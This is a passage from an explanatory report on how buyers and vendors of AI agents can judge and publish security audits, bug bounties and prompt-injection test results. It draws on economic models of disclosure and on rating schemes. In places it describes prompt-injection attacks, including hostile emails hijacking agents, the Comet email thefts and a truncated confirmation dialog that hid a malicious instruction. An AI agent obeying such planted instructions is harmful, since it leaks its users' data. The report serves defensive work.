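Repairs take longer still. At the latest count, Patch the Planet's engineers had found 2,055 issues, or nearly 29 per codebase. They had written repairs for a third of these, and the projects had accepted repairs for 23%. AI can help with repairs too, but less reliably. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) describes a test of 6,080 repairs that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recently disclosed flaws. Of these repairs, 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one or did both, and only 26.0% fully resolved the problem. Six flaws are a small sample and newer models may do better, but a maintainer who accepted such repairs without reading them would take a serious risk.

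For a company with a security team, these tools remove most of the remaining cost argument. The company can scan each release cheaply and pay an outside specialist to check the findings. A scan alone isn't an audit, since the vendor runs it and nobody outside sees the result. It can also miss a lot. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said the engineers had found old bugs that several audits and an extensive AI search had overlooked. Reading code also doesn't show how often a hostile web page will fool the model.

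Volunteers gain less because they lack the time to act on reports. If a free scan returns 30 findings to a maintainer with one spare evening a week, most will go unfixed for months. Patch the Planet is more useful to such a project because its engineers check each finding and write the fix.

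## What should a reader infer when an audit or bounty is missing?

When a product has no published audit, outsiders can't confirm the vendor's security claims. A missing audit is only weak evidence that the product is insecure, because most agent vendors, good and bad, haven't published one. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what buyers should infer from a seller's silence, and their models help explain when it should worry a buyer.

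### Good products that nobody can recognise

The usual starting point is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars to study what happens when sellers know more than buyers. A car's owner knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which makes owners of good cars reluctant to sell.

In Akerlof's example, the value of a car to its owner is anywhere from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. Buyers value each car at one and a half times as much as its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the cars on offer are worth 0.5 to their owners on average and 0.75 to buyers, and nobody will pay 1. No cars sell at any other price *p* either, because the cars on offer are worth only 3*p*/4 to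 buyers on average.

Agent vendors have a milder version of this problem. A startup that spends three months on its sandbox and one that spends an afternoon can both advertise "enterprise-grade security". Akerlof points out that when buyers can't tell sellers apart, good quality mostly benefits sellers as a group, by raising buyers' average expectations, rather than the seller who paid for it. The agent market hasn't collapsed, since buyers can see for themselves how well an agent does its job, but they can't see how secure it is, which gives vendors a reason to spend less on security.

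### When silence means the worst

A seller of a good product can avoid this problem by proving its quality. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper by Paul Milgrom from the same year showed how far-reaching the effects of such proof can be.

Suppose that outside specialists have given every agent a security score from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score. Each vendor knows its own score and can publish it for free but can't fake it, and buyers know all of this. If nobody publishes, buyers will assume that each agent has the average score, 3. Vendors with a 4 or 5 will therefore publish. The unpublished scores now average 2, so vendors with a 3 publish too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so vendors with a 2 publish. Only vendors with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can safely assume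 that any vendor that hasn't published has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

Because audits cost money and many agent vendors have no result to publish, a missing audit doesn't by itself show that a vendor is hiding a bad result. It would be strong evidence of that if audits were free and every vendor had a result.

Robert Verrecchia worked out the effect of cost in 1983. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and proving a product's value costs the vendor 10. A vendor will pay only if its product's value, minus 10, is at least what buyers would pay for a silent product. If *t* is the value at which a vendor is indifferent, the silent products are worth between 0 and *t*, or *t*/2 on average:

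*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Vendors with products worth less than 20 stay silent, and buyers value a silent vendor's product at 10. If the cost rises to 30, the cutoff rises to 60 and buyers value a silent vendor's product at 30. At a cost of 50, practically nobody publishes, so buyers value a silent vendor's product at the average of 50 and learn nothing from the silence. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's result the same way: the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a company discloses it.

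Ronald Dye considered sellers who may have nothing to disclose in 1985. A vendor that has never had an audit can't easily prove it, so a vendor with a bad report can hide among the vendors with no report. Take the same products, make publishing free, and let *q* be the share of vendors with no report. Those vendors' products are worth 50 on average. A vendor with a report stays silent only if the report puts its product below *v*, the value that buyers give to silent products. The value *v* is then the average over both groups:

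*v* = [50*q* + (1 − *q*)(*v*/100)(*v*/2)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(*v*/100)]

| Share of vendors with no report | Value of a silent product (the average product is worth 50) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

When nine in ten vendors have no report, buyers should value a product without a published report almost as highly as an average one. When only one in ten vendors has no report, that product is worth less than half the average. These numbers are invented, but *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails across several models of this kind if sellers may lack evidence and can't prove that they lack it.

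*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations are special cases of one theory, in which each seller has its own cost of disclosure and buyers can't see it. The theory treats a vendor with no report as one whose cost is infinite. Vendors disclose more when their costs are lower, so a buyer should ask what an audit would have cost the vendor. Silence from a company that could easily afford an audit is more suspicious than silence from a volunteer.

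Bertomeu and colleagues also show that disclosure costs don't always leave some sellers silent, contrary to a common assumption. If a few products are disastrous enough, buyers will think so badly of silent sellers that everyone else will pay to disclose rather than be mistaken for a disaster. Agents that leak whole mailboxes seem like good candidates for such products, yet most vendors still publish no audit, possibly because buyers don't think badly enough of vendors that stay silent.

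### How people read silence in practice

Experimental evidence suggests that people are too generous to silent sellers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a simple game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other then guessed the number. Guessers earned more when their guesses were closer, and the players who knew the number earned more when the guesses were higher. Revealing the number was free, and everyone knew that the silent player had one, so the game should have unravelled like the security scores above.

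Secrecy unravelled only partly. Players revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. When silent partners mostly have 1s, a guesser who assumes a 2 rewards the partner for keeping quiet. The silent players seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected guessers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

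The guessers' mistakes were a problem when they didn't get repeated feedback, and agent users get very little of it. Someone whose agent leaked an email last month may never find out. But many vendors who disclose no audit don't have one to hide, whereas every silent player in the experiment was hiding a number. It is therefore correct to give silent vendors some benefit of the doubt that would be a mistake in the game.

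### How much should a missing audit change your mind?

Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious unrepaired flaw. The table shows two imaginary markets. The percentages in the first two rows are made up for illustration, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Market with few audits | Market with many audits |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed products with no published audit | 85% | 60% |
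| Sound products with no published audit | 69% | 10% |
| All products with no published audit | 77% | 35% |
| Chance of a flaw if there is no published audit | 55% | 86% |
| Chance of a flaw if there is a published audit | 33% | 31% |

In the first market, the chance of a flaw in a product without an audit is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.69) ≈ 0.55

The missing audit has moved the buyer only from 50% to 55%. In the second market, the same calculation gives 0.30/0.35, or 86%.

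The two markets differ in how well audits separate sound products from flawed ones, as well as in how common audits are. But rarity alone limits what a missing audit can prove. Suppose no flawed product in the first market had an audit, so that audits separated the two groups as well as possible. Of every 100 products, 50 would be flawed and 77 would still lack an audit, so the chance of a flaw in an unaudited product would be 50/77, or 65%. While three-quarters of products lack an audit, a missing one can't be strong evidence of a flaw, however good audits are. The first market roughly matches the one for agents at the end of 2025, when the AI Agent Index found no public information about outside testing for 23 of 30 products.

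A published audit is about equally good news in both markets, so buyers can give a vendor a lot of credit for publishing one today without thinking much worse of vendors that haven't.

The inference also depends on the buyer's initial estimate. A buyer who first puts the chance of a flaw at 20% would raise it to about 24% in the first market and 60% in the second.

The same reasoning applies to bounties and disclosure policies, and it works best when buyers compare a vendor with others of its kind. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, nearly all model providers had a public way to report a flaw, but most companies selling data-science platforms did not. A buyer can therefore infer much more from its absence at a model provider than at a data-science platform company.

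### Insecure, careless, unverified or false?

A reader who finds no audit supporting a vendor's claim might conclude that the product is insecure, that the vendor is careless, that the claim is unverified, or that the claim is false. People often infer one of these conclusions from another, but each needs different evidence.

When an audit or bounty is missing and no other public evidence supports a security claim, a reader can infer that the claim is unverified. "Unverified" describes only what outsiders know, not the software itself. That status can change even if the code doesn't, as it did for Comet when Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026.

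At present, a missing audit only slightly raises the probability that a system is insecure. An audit doesn't prove that a system is secure either, as Comet's history illustrates.

Whether a vendor without an audit or bounty has been careless depends on what it could reasonably have done. OpenClaw had neither in early 2026, but its maintainers were working through about a dozen flaw reports a day, so it is hard to call them careless. A well-funded company that had never let an outsider attack its browser agent could more fairly be called careless, though a buyer would first have to rule out a private test.

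Calling a claim false requires evidence against the claim itself. If deepdelver's account of Delve is right, a public page listed a penetration test when the company had only had a vulnerability scan. That claim would be false, but showing it took someone who knew what had really happened, not just missing paperwork. Demonstrating a working injection would likewise show that a claim that an agent "blocks prompt injection" is false.

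### "Not audited", "audited" and "audit coming soon"

A vendor that states "nobody outside the company has audited this product" gives buyers more information than one that says nothing. If the statement is true, the vendor isn't hiding a bad report. In Dye's model, with half of vendors lacking a report, a product whose vendor really has none is worth 50 and a silent vendor's product is worth 41, so buyers should prefer the candid vendor. A vendor with a bad report could claim to have none, but that would be lying to customers about a fact the auditors know, which is much riskier than saying nothing.

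A vendor that hasn't published an audit may never have had one, may have had a good one that it never thought to publish, or may have had a terrible one. Audits are rare, so the first is the most likely.

The claim "audited by a leading security firm", with no report, is better than nothing if the vendor names the firm, because the firm could object to a false claim. But the vendor has still chosen to leave out the scope, findings and date. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who has a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime, and a sensible customer who wonders what the other charts look like.

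Readers should be especially suspicious of an undated audit. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) analyses a market in which sellers hold accurate information of different ages and can pay to certify how fresh it is. Sellers of fresh information certify it, while the others don't disclose its age. A vendor with a report from last month would probably mention the month, so readers should assume that an undated audit is old.

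A promise of a future audit is no evidence about the security of the current version. If the promise names an auditor, a scope and a date, it is some evidence of the vendor's intentions, because outsiders can then notice if the date passes without an audit. After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it was looking for independent auditors. The announcement was reasonable, but a customer deciding that week whether to keep using the gateway had to treat it as unaudited.

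### Does this punish honest vendors?

If buyers reject a vendor for admitting that it has no audit but still consider a competitor that stays silent, vendors will learn not to admit it. This is a serious objection to making an issue of missing audits, and the Jin experiment suggests that it is realistic. The silent players did well because the guessers gave them the benefit of the doubt.

Buyers can fix the unequal treatment behind this objection without treating unaudited products as audited. They should rate a silent vendor no higher than one that admits to having no audit. A company that sends vendors a questionnaire can do this by counting a blank answer as "no". A candid vendor then loses nothing by answering, and gains a little because the buyer doesn't have to wonder whether it is hiding a report.

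This works less well for an individual who is choosing between two browser agents and never sends a questionnaire. A plain "not audited" on one product's page will probably still put some people off, while the lack of any audit status on the other page goes unnoticed. Until more vendors publish their audit status, the first to admit they have no audit may lose some customers.

### What can stand in for an audit?

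A product with no audit may still have other public evidence of its security. Published security advisories are among the most useful because they show that somebody is looking for flaws and that the vendor responds. GitLab's database lists many for OpenClaw, and many of them are specific. In one, the macOS app asked for confirmation before running a message from a link, but the confirmation box showed only the first 240 characters while the app ran the whole message. An attacker could fill the visible part with harmless text and blank space and put the malicious instruction after it. Other entries specify that a flaw affects only people who installed an optional add-on, so most users can ignore it.

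Another advisory in the same list is less helpful. Its warning that prompt injection "may alter agent behavior" gives users nothing to check.

Repair times add to this if the vendor publishes the dates of each report and fix. It is best to measure them up to a successful retest, since a quick first repair can fail its retest, as Perplexity's did. A short average can also mean that a vendor fixes easy flaws quickly and leaves hard ones open, so the oldest unrepaired flaw is worth asking about.

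A documented sandbox is good evidence of a different kind, because it limits the damage even after an attacker has fooled the model. The documentation should specify which folders and network addresses the agent can reach and whether the sandbox is on by default. If the code is open, a competent user can test this in an afternoon by telling the agent to read a forbidden file. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which rates 100 agents, recommends that companies make "documented and tested sandboxing" a condition of purchase. It estimates that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a container or the cloud by about 6. These factors come from the paper's own scoring system, not from counts of real attacks. A sandbox also can't stop theft through a permitted route. If an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker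 can have it email the secrets out.

Reproducible tests may be the best substitute for a missing audit or bounty when the risk is prompt injection. A vendor can publish the attacks, the product version, the settings and the number of attempts, so that anyone can rerun the test after the next update. One advantage over an audit report is that the reader doesn't have to trust the tester. But the vendor still picks the attacks and can tune the product to resist the ones it has published, so outsiders should add some of their own.

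For any of these, readers should look for evidence that a protection blocks attacks, because a detailed log is useful after emails are stolen but doesn't prevent the theft. Neelou and colleagues found that 37% of the agents they rated were good at recording what happened but poor at preventing or limiting harm.

### Can an outside rating do the reader's work?

Few people have time to weigh all this for every product, so a trustworthy rating would help. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), the project behind the 100-agent study, is a recent attempt at one. It scores each agent's attack surface (how easily someone could compromise it), its blast radius (how much damage that would do) and its defences.

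Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes an automated AI pipeline that gathers public evidence and calculates the scores, with people reviewing whatever it flags. Each of five kinds of defence can earn up to 3 points, but it earns all 3 only with public evidence such as inspectable code or published research. Technical documentation from the vendor earns at most 2 points, and a defence whose existence the raters can only infer earns 1. This handles missing evidence sensibly because it treats an unsupported claim as unverified rather than false.

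The project's best-known finding is that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence behind them. A press release on TMCnet (2026) overstated this by saying that 83% of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that independent verification means evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents. A large customer who signs a confidentiality agreement may be able to verify some of the 83%. AIRQ's raters also didn't attack the agents, so the figure doesn't show how many of the defences would fail.

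Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defences other than monitoring. If that is right, a buyer can infer almost nothing from a missing SOC 2 report about whether the agent resists attack.

AIRQ has some serious weaknesses as a security rating. The first thing buyers will see is the headline score, which combines attack surface (*A*), blast radius (*B*) and defences (*D*):

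AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

An imaginary agent might have an attack surface of 6 out of 10 ("high risk" in AIRQ's guide), a blast radius of 9 out of 10 ("critical risk") and defences of only 3 out of 15 ("high risk"). Yet its headline score would be about 6.2, which the guide labels "minimal risk". If the vendor made the agent less dangerous by removing some of its permissions, cutting the blast radius to 4, the score would fall to about 2.8 and the rating would worsen to "critical risk".

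Adversa AI intends the score to reward capability, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring agent can be poorly defended. But a buyer who reads the score as a measure of safety could choose a poorly defended product. The separate scores for defences and blast radius are much more useful for judging safety.

The scoring can also make a vendor that publishes its flaws look easier to attack than one that hides them. A published high-severity CVE adds 2 points to the relevant part of the attack surface, which is scored out of 5, while an agent that nobody has studied gets no addition. Neelou and colleagues know this and sensibly advise buyers to "read a clean record as unexamined, not safe", but they don't apply that advice in their scores.

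The report's three named authors all list Adversa AI among their affiliations. Adversa AI leads the project and sells agent security, so it stands to gain customers if companies believe that agents are poorly defended. The report calls itself independent, which is fair with respect to the vendors it rates. Reviewers from several other organisations took part, and anyone can recalculate a score using the published formula. A reader should still be slower to accept the report's alarming totals than its descriptions of particular products, which are easier to check.

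AIRQ also excludes agents with no public security evidence, so it can't help with the obscure products that buyers know least about. A rival scheme, the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), may do better there. It covers MCP servers as well as models and agents. Under its rules, any organisation can run the tests if it keeps the raw results for inspection, gets stable scores when it repeats them and discloses when it is rating its own products. Those rules are good, but the disclosure rule wouldn't cover a security company that profits from giving other companies' products low marks.

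### More permissions, more evidence

The evidence a buyer requires should depend mostly on what the agent can do, because a 55% chance of a serious flaw is tolerable in an agent that reads public web pages but not in one that pays invoices.

Neelou and colleagues divide agents into those that only read, those that also write, and those that also execute code or commands. This is a good start, but "only reads" can be misleading, as the email thefts through Comet show. An agent that can read private data and contact the outside world belongs with the riskier agents, even if it can't change files.

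Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. A programmer can reverse a bad code change in minutes, while a payment may be impossible to recover. The table is one reasonable way to match evidence to permissions.

| What the agent can do | Evidence to require | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read public pages, with no access to private data | A way to report flaws, and recent updates | Use it anyway for unimportant work |
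| Read private data and contact outside addresses | Prompt injection tests for the current version, with the number of attempts, and documented limits on outgoing traffic | Keep private accounts signed out |
| Send messages or change records | The same, plus evidence that approval steps block unapproved actions | Let it write drafts for a person to send |
| Run code, spend money or hold powerful credentials | A recent outside audit with published findings and a fix review, a tested sandbox that is on by default, and a bounty or a well-staffed reporting channel | Withhold the permission, or isolate the agent on a separate machine |

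An agent's permissions depend on the customer's setup as much as on the product. One company may let an agent search its help pages while another connects the same agent to its payment system, and the second company needs far more evidence. Neelou and colleagues recommend assessing a product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has configured it. They also want two people to approve irreversible financial or infrastructure actions, whatever the vendor has published.

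The requirement shouldn't be lower for a small vendor. A volunteer has good reasons for not having an audit, but a flaw in the software does the same damage whoever wrote it. A company that wants to connect a volunteer's MCP server to its payroll database can pay for its own review of the code, or give the server a copy of only the few columns it needs, with the bank details removed.

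## How should vendors publish audit status and test results?

A vendor should publish a short, dated statement of who examined which version of its product, what they found and what is still unrepaired. If nobody outside the company has examined the product, the vendor should say so in the statement. Existing standards require less than this. Most of them help researchers report flaws, and only one of the common formats has a place to record an audit.

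### What the existing formats cover

The simplest format is security.txt, a small text file that a website keeps at a standard address. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich) requires the file to include a contact for reporting flaws and an expiry date, which it recommends setting less than a year ahead. A link to the vendor's disclosure policy is optional. IANA's official list of fields, *security.txt Fields* (2021), now also includes "Bug-Bounty", which a vendor can set to "True" or "False". "False" is useful because a vendor can use it to state plainly that it pays nothing. No equivalent field exists for audits, although anyone can propose one.

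Open-source projects often keep a file called SECURITY.md with their code. GitHub's *Adding a security policy to your repository* tells maintainers to list the versions they support and explain how to report a flaw. The file is free text, so a project could add its audit status without waiting for a new standard.

ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for receiving reports of flaws and announcing repairs. The contents list in the American edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018 (2019)* (2019), includes affected products, severity, remedy and revision history among the elements of a public notice about a flaw. The only specific element it lists as required for a disclosure policy is a way to make contact. Scope is recommended, and a disclosure timeline is optional. The standard deals with individual flaws, so a vendor could follow it without mentioning whether it has had an audit.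 ISO (2018) confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024 but now lists it as due for revision.

Security Insights, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is the format with a place for audits. A project fills in a file that programs can read. One of these programs, LFX Insights, checks projects against a set of minimum security requirements, according to OpenSSF's *Security Insights Specification*. OpenSSF's *Security Insights (v2.2.0)* defines the fields for assessments and bounties.

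| Field | Required? | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `self` (under `assessments`) | Yes | The project's assessment of its own software |
| `third-party` (under `assessments`) | No | A list of assessments by outsiders |
| `comment` (in each assessment) | Yes | Notes on its findings or purpose |
| `name`, `date`, `evidence` (in each assessment) | No | The report's name, its publication date and a link to it |
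| `reports-accepted` | Yes | Whether the project accepts reports of flaws |
| `bug-bounty-available` | Yes | Whether the project offers a bounty |
| `bug-bounty-program` | No | A link to the bounty's details |
| `in-scope`, `out-of-scope` | No | What the reporting process covers and leaves out |

The format handles bounties better than audits. A project must state whether it has a bounty, but it can leave out the list of third-party assessments. If the list is missing, a reader can't tell whether the project has had no audit or just didn't record one. OpenSSF could fix this by requiring the list and accepting "none" as an answer.

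The date field can also mislead, because it holds the date of publication, not the date of the work. A correctly completed entry for the Comet audit would make the tests look ten months newer than they were.

The format has no separate fields for who did the audit, who paid for it, which version was tested, how much effort it took or how severe the findings were. A project could put these details in the comment, but programs can't easily compare them there. The format was better in one respect under an older OpenSSF schema, which required an expiration date and had a field for the release that the file described. Version 2.2.0 instead requires the date of the last review, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the information is out of date.

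### How auditors and projects publish reports

Clients usually decide whether an audit report becomes public. Trail of Bits' large public catalogue contains only the reports that clients "clear for release". A client that dislikes its result can withhold the report, so readers can't tell from the catalogue how often audits go well.

A full audit report contains more than a list of flaws. The invented sample in Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* gives the audit's dates and effort on its cover, with the effort listed as four engineers and ten person-weeks. Each finding comes with a quick repair and a longer-term one. The fix review at the end lists two flaws as repaired in a named version and a third as "Open · risk accepted". An outsider learns a lot from that third entry, but it is the one a vendor is least likely to advertise.

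Trail of Bits claims, on a sales page about its competitors, that most firms' reports don't state how much effort an audit took. But at least one competitor, the Berlin security firm Cure53 (2024), reported spending twenty days on its audit of two cryptographic code libraries.

One of those libraries, noble-curves, has a very good status statement, although it isn't agent software. It gets about 26 million downloads a week. The project's description, reproduced on Socket's *@noble/curves* page, lists four audits by outside firms, with the version, month, auditor and scope of each. Readers can see that the second audit, in September 2023, covered only the code for one blockchain system and the modules it depends on. The latest, in August 2026, covered all of version 2.3.0, while the current version is 2.4.0. The project lists its own AI-assisted audits separately and describes a known weakness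 that it hasn't removed.

The statement doesn't give the number of findings or confirm that the auditors checked the fixes, and it links to the reports for the first three audits but not the latest.

Even open projects can leave it unclear who paid for an audit. Cure53 says Paul Miller, the library's maintainer, commissioned the 2024 audit, while the project says OpenSats funded it. For the first audit, the project thanks Ryan Shea for the funding, but Trail of Bits' *noble-curves Library* (2023) names Citizen Technologies as the client. The two records may describe the same arrangement, but a reader can't be sure. An audit statement should therefore name both who ordered the audit and who paid for it.

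Vendors often withhold the whole report when an audit covers an agent. Even the detailed account of Trail of Bits' Comet audit left out how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded, so readers know that the attacks could work, but not how often.

### What a useful statement contains

Each item in a statement should prevent a mistake that a reasonable reader might otherwise make.

| Item | The mistake it prevents |
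|---|---|
| Auditor's name | Assuming that specialists did the work, when it was the vendor's staff or an automated scanner |
| Who chose and paid the auditor | Assuming that the auditor had no reason to please the vendor |
| Dates of the work | Taking a newly published report for a recent test |
| Version or commit (an identifier for one exact state of the code) | Assuming that the audit covers the version on offer today |
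| Scope and exclusions | Treating an audit of one connector as an audit of the whole agent |
| Method and effort | Giving four hours of reading the same weight as three weeks of attacks |
| Findings by severity | Thinking that "audited" means the auditors found nothing |
| Repairs that the auditor checked | Relying on the vendor's word that a repair works |
| Open issues | Assuming that the vendor repaired everything |
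| Expiry condition | Relying on the statement for years |

A sensible audit statement expires on a fixed date or when the vendor changes the model or adds a powerful permission, whichever comes first. If every release invalidated the audit, a project that releases as often as OpenClaw would never have a valid one. A date alone isn't enough, because a vendor could give the agent access to payments the day after the audit. Between audits, the vendor can list what has changed since the last one.

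For prompt injection tests, vendors should also publish the version of every model that may answer a request, including any backup model, the number of attempts, the attack success rate with its margin of uncertainty, and whether the attackers could learn from their failures. Without that last detail, a reader could mistake a replay of old attacks for a test against a determined attacker.

For a bounty, the statement should start with the scope, so that nobody wrongly assumes the bounty covers prompt injection. It should give the range of payments and the typical payment. It should also give the number of reports received and accepted, which shows whether anyone is using the bounty, along with the usual time to fix a flaw and the age of the oldest unfixed one. The statement should explain when the vendor publishes an advisory, because a vendor can pay for a report of a flaw without telling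 its users.

### Two model statements

Mailwren is an invented agent that sorts and answers email. If it had had an audit by an equally invented firm, its vendor could write:

> This statement gives Mailwren's audit status on 1 December 2026. Fernhill Security, which we chose and paid, audited Mailwren 4.2.0 (commit 9f3c1ab) from 7 to 25 September 2026. Its specialists spent six person-weeks reading the code of the harness and mail connector and attacking a running copy. They did not examine our phone app or servers. They found 11 flaws (1 high, 4 medium and 6 low) and have confirmed that we repaired nine in version 4.2.3. One medium and one low flaw remain open, and the linked report explains how to avoid them. The testers also tried 40 prompt injections 15 times each, using the model version named in the report. Two of the 40 worked at least once (5%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 17%),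 succeeding in 9 of their 30 combined tries. The testers did not revise attacks that failed. We pay $200 to $5,000 for reports of flaws in the harness and connector, including prompt injections that expose email. This year we received 64 reports and accepted 11. Our median repair took 19 days, and our oldest open report is 71 days old. We publish an advisory within 30 days of each repair. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model or let Mailwren do anything new without approval.

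Nine of the 600 attempts succeeded, so the vendor could truthfully have advertised an attack success rate of 1.5%. That would hide the more worrying fact that an attacker who finds one of the two working injections can expect it to succeed about 30% of the time.

If Mailwren were instead the work of two volunteers, they could write:

> As of 1 December 2026, nobody outside the project has audited Mailwren or tested it for prompt injection. We have no bounty and no money for an audit. Mailwren can read your whole mailbox and send messages, and you should assume that a hostile email can take control of it. Approval before sending is on by default, and we advise you to leave it on. We have tested this setting ourselves, and the commands and results are in the "tests" folder. We ask you to report flaws privately to the address below. We read reports every weekend and publish an advisory for every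 flaw we repair. We will review this statement by 1 March 2027.

A vendor can write the second statement in perhaps half an hour, at no cost. Users learn from it what could go wrong and which setting to leave alone, though it gives them no evidence that Mailwren is secure.

### "Audited", "enterprise-grade" and "SOC 2 compliant"

Marketing phrases such as "audited" leave out most of this information. The word could describe both noble-curves and the 25 AI projects that Ada Logics reviewed for four hours each. It is useful only with a version, a scope and a link to the report.

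"Enterprise-grade" is worse because nobody has defined it, so even an auditor who found a critical flaw in Mailwren could not show that the claim was false. If the vendor means that administrators can control which mailboxes the agent opens, it should say so, because customers can check that.

"SOC 2 compliant" refers to a real examination, but it omits the type of report, the period covered and any failures the accountant recorded. A vendor could more accurately write, "An accounting firm examined our company's security controls from January to June 2026 and reported two exceptions. It did not attack our product, Mailwren." A buyer who reads this won't mistake the report for a test of the product.

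Auditors can discourage vague claims by setting rules for the use of their names. Cantina, a marketplace for security reviews of cryptocurrency software, encourages clients to link to the finished report when they announce a review. As an example of a bad announcement, it gives one about a review that is about to start. Cantina benefits from the publicity, but the rule is a good one. An agent vendor that mentions a planned audit can keep the claim clear by adding that the product is "not yet audited".

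### How to publish a vendor's own tests

A vendor's own tests can be good evidence if other people can repeat them. The vendor should state that its staff ran the tests, then give the commands, the test data and the exact commit. It should avoid words such as "verified" and "validated", which suggest that somebody else checked.

ShieldNet 360's *Security Report* (2026) does much of this well. It covers Prompt Gate, a program that detects secrets such as access keys, and includes the commands for its accuracy tests. ShieldNet 360 also discloses that the program caught only 16 of 22 secrets. The company explains that the six missed secrets were fragments, and that it would rather miss some secrets than annoy users with false alarms.

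But the report identifies the code only as "commit on main", the project's main branch, which changes all the time. Someone who runs the commands six months later will test different code. If the result differs, they can't tell whether the report was wrong or the program has changed. Including the commit's identifier would easily have solved this.

The summary also describes disguised secrets as "all detected", but only further down does the reader learn that there were just six. A program that misses 39% of such secrets would still catch all six about 5% of the time. Writing "6 of 6" in the summary would have warned readers not to rely heavily on the result.

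*CAAS*, a proposal on a forum for Bitcoin developers, takes the idea of repeatable tests further. It argues that a PDF audit report can't be run and doesn't change when the code does. Under the proposal, every security claim would have an automated test, and the project would delete any claim without one. This would work well for ordinary flaws, because a test can show at once that an old bug has returned. It couldn't replace auditors, though, because a test checks only for weaknesses somebody has already thought of.

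Agents are harder to retest than ordinary code. The commit identifies the exact version of the harness, but the model often runs on another company's servers, and that company may change or withdraw it. The vendor should therefore record the model version and publish a log of every attempt, including the failures. Results also vary by chance. If an attack works 5% of the time, 100 new attempts have about a 13% chance of producing eight or more successes, so a rerun with eight successes doesn't show that the vendor lied.

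An outsider who repeats a vendor's test has confirmed the result but hasn't looked for new attacks. The vendor should describe this work as a repeat of its own test, not as an independent audit.

### Flaws that affect several vendors

A prompt injection that works on one company's agent often works on others, so a report to one vendor may leave the rest exposed. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre called for coordinated disclosure, in which a report reaches every company the flaw affects. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this.

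The researchers began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulting 49 experts. One form from OpenAI had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most recorded only the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the person reporting the flaw had accessed it. Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website than inside another company's coding tool.

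FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. People reporting a flaw first answer whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Those who answer yes to the third question get directions to the proper authorities instead of the normal form, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For everyone else, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

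The tool then produces a file that other programs can read. The reporter can download it or choose recipients from dozens of AI developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests likely recipients but doesn't keep a central copy of the report.

This would save researchers a lot of repeated work, and it suits agents well because one product may combine several companies' software. But Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether people report more flaws with it or vendors repair them faster. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread through a supply chain, which is a significant gap for agent infrastructure because one faulty connector can end up in many products.

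Better delivery of reports doesn't guarantee a repair. Piao and colleagues write that researchers reported a hidden-character attack on several companies' language software, but most providers didn't fix it at the time. Wider delivery also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the repair, sending it to 20 recipients raises the chance of at least one leak to about 18%. A reporter should therefore send full details only to companies that can repair the flaw, and a shorter notice to everyone else.

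### When to delay or leave out details

Vendors have a good reason to keep some details private for a while. Publishing a working exploit before the flaw is fixed shows attackers how to use it, and most users can't protect themselves in time. An audit report may also contain passwords, customers' names or the addresses of internal systems, which a vendor can permanently remove without making the findings less useful.

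The delay in publishing needs an end date. When Trail of Bits finds a flaw in someone else's software, it normally gives the vendor 90 days to repair it. If the vendor neither repairs the flaw nor tries to propose another timetable in that time, Trail of Bits publishes the details. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually complicated.

A fixed publication date matters even more for prompt injection. A vendor that promises to publish "after the repair" might never have to, because nobody has a complete repair. Under a 90-day limit, the account of the Comet audit would have appeared by the end of July 2025 instead of the following February. Brave published a similar attack in August 2025, so by autumn withholding the account did little to keep the general method from attackers.

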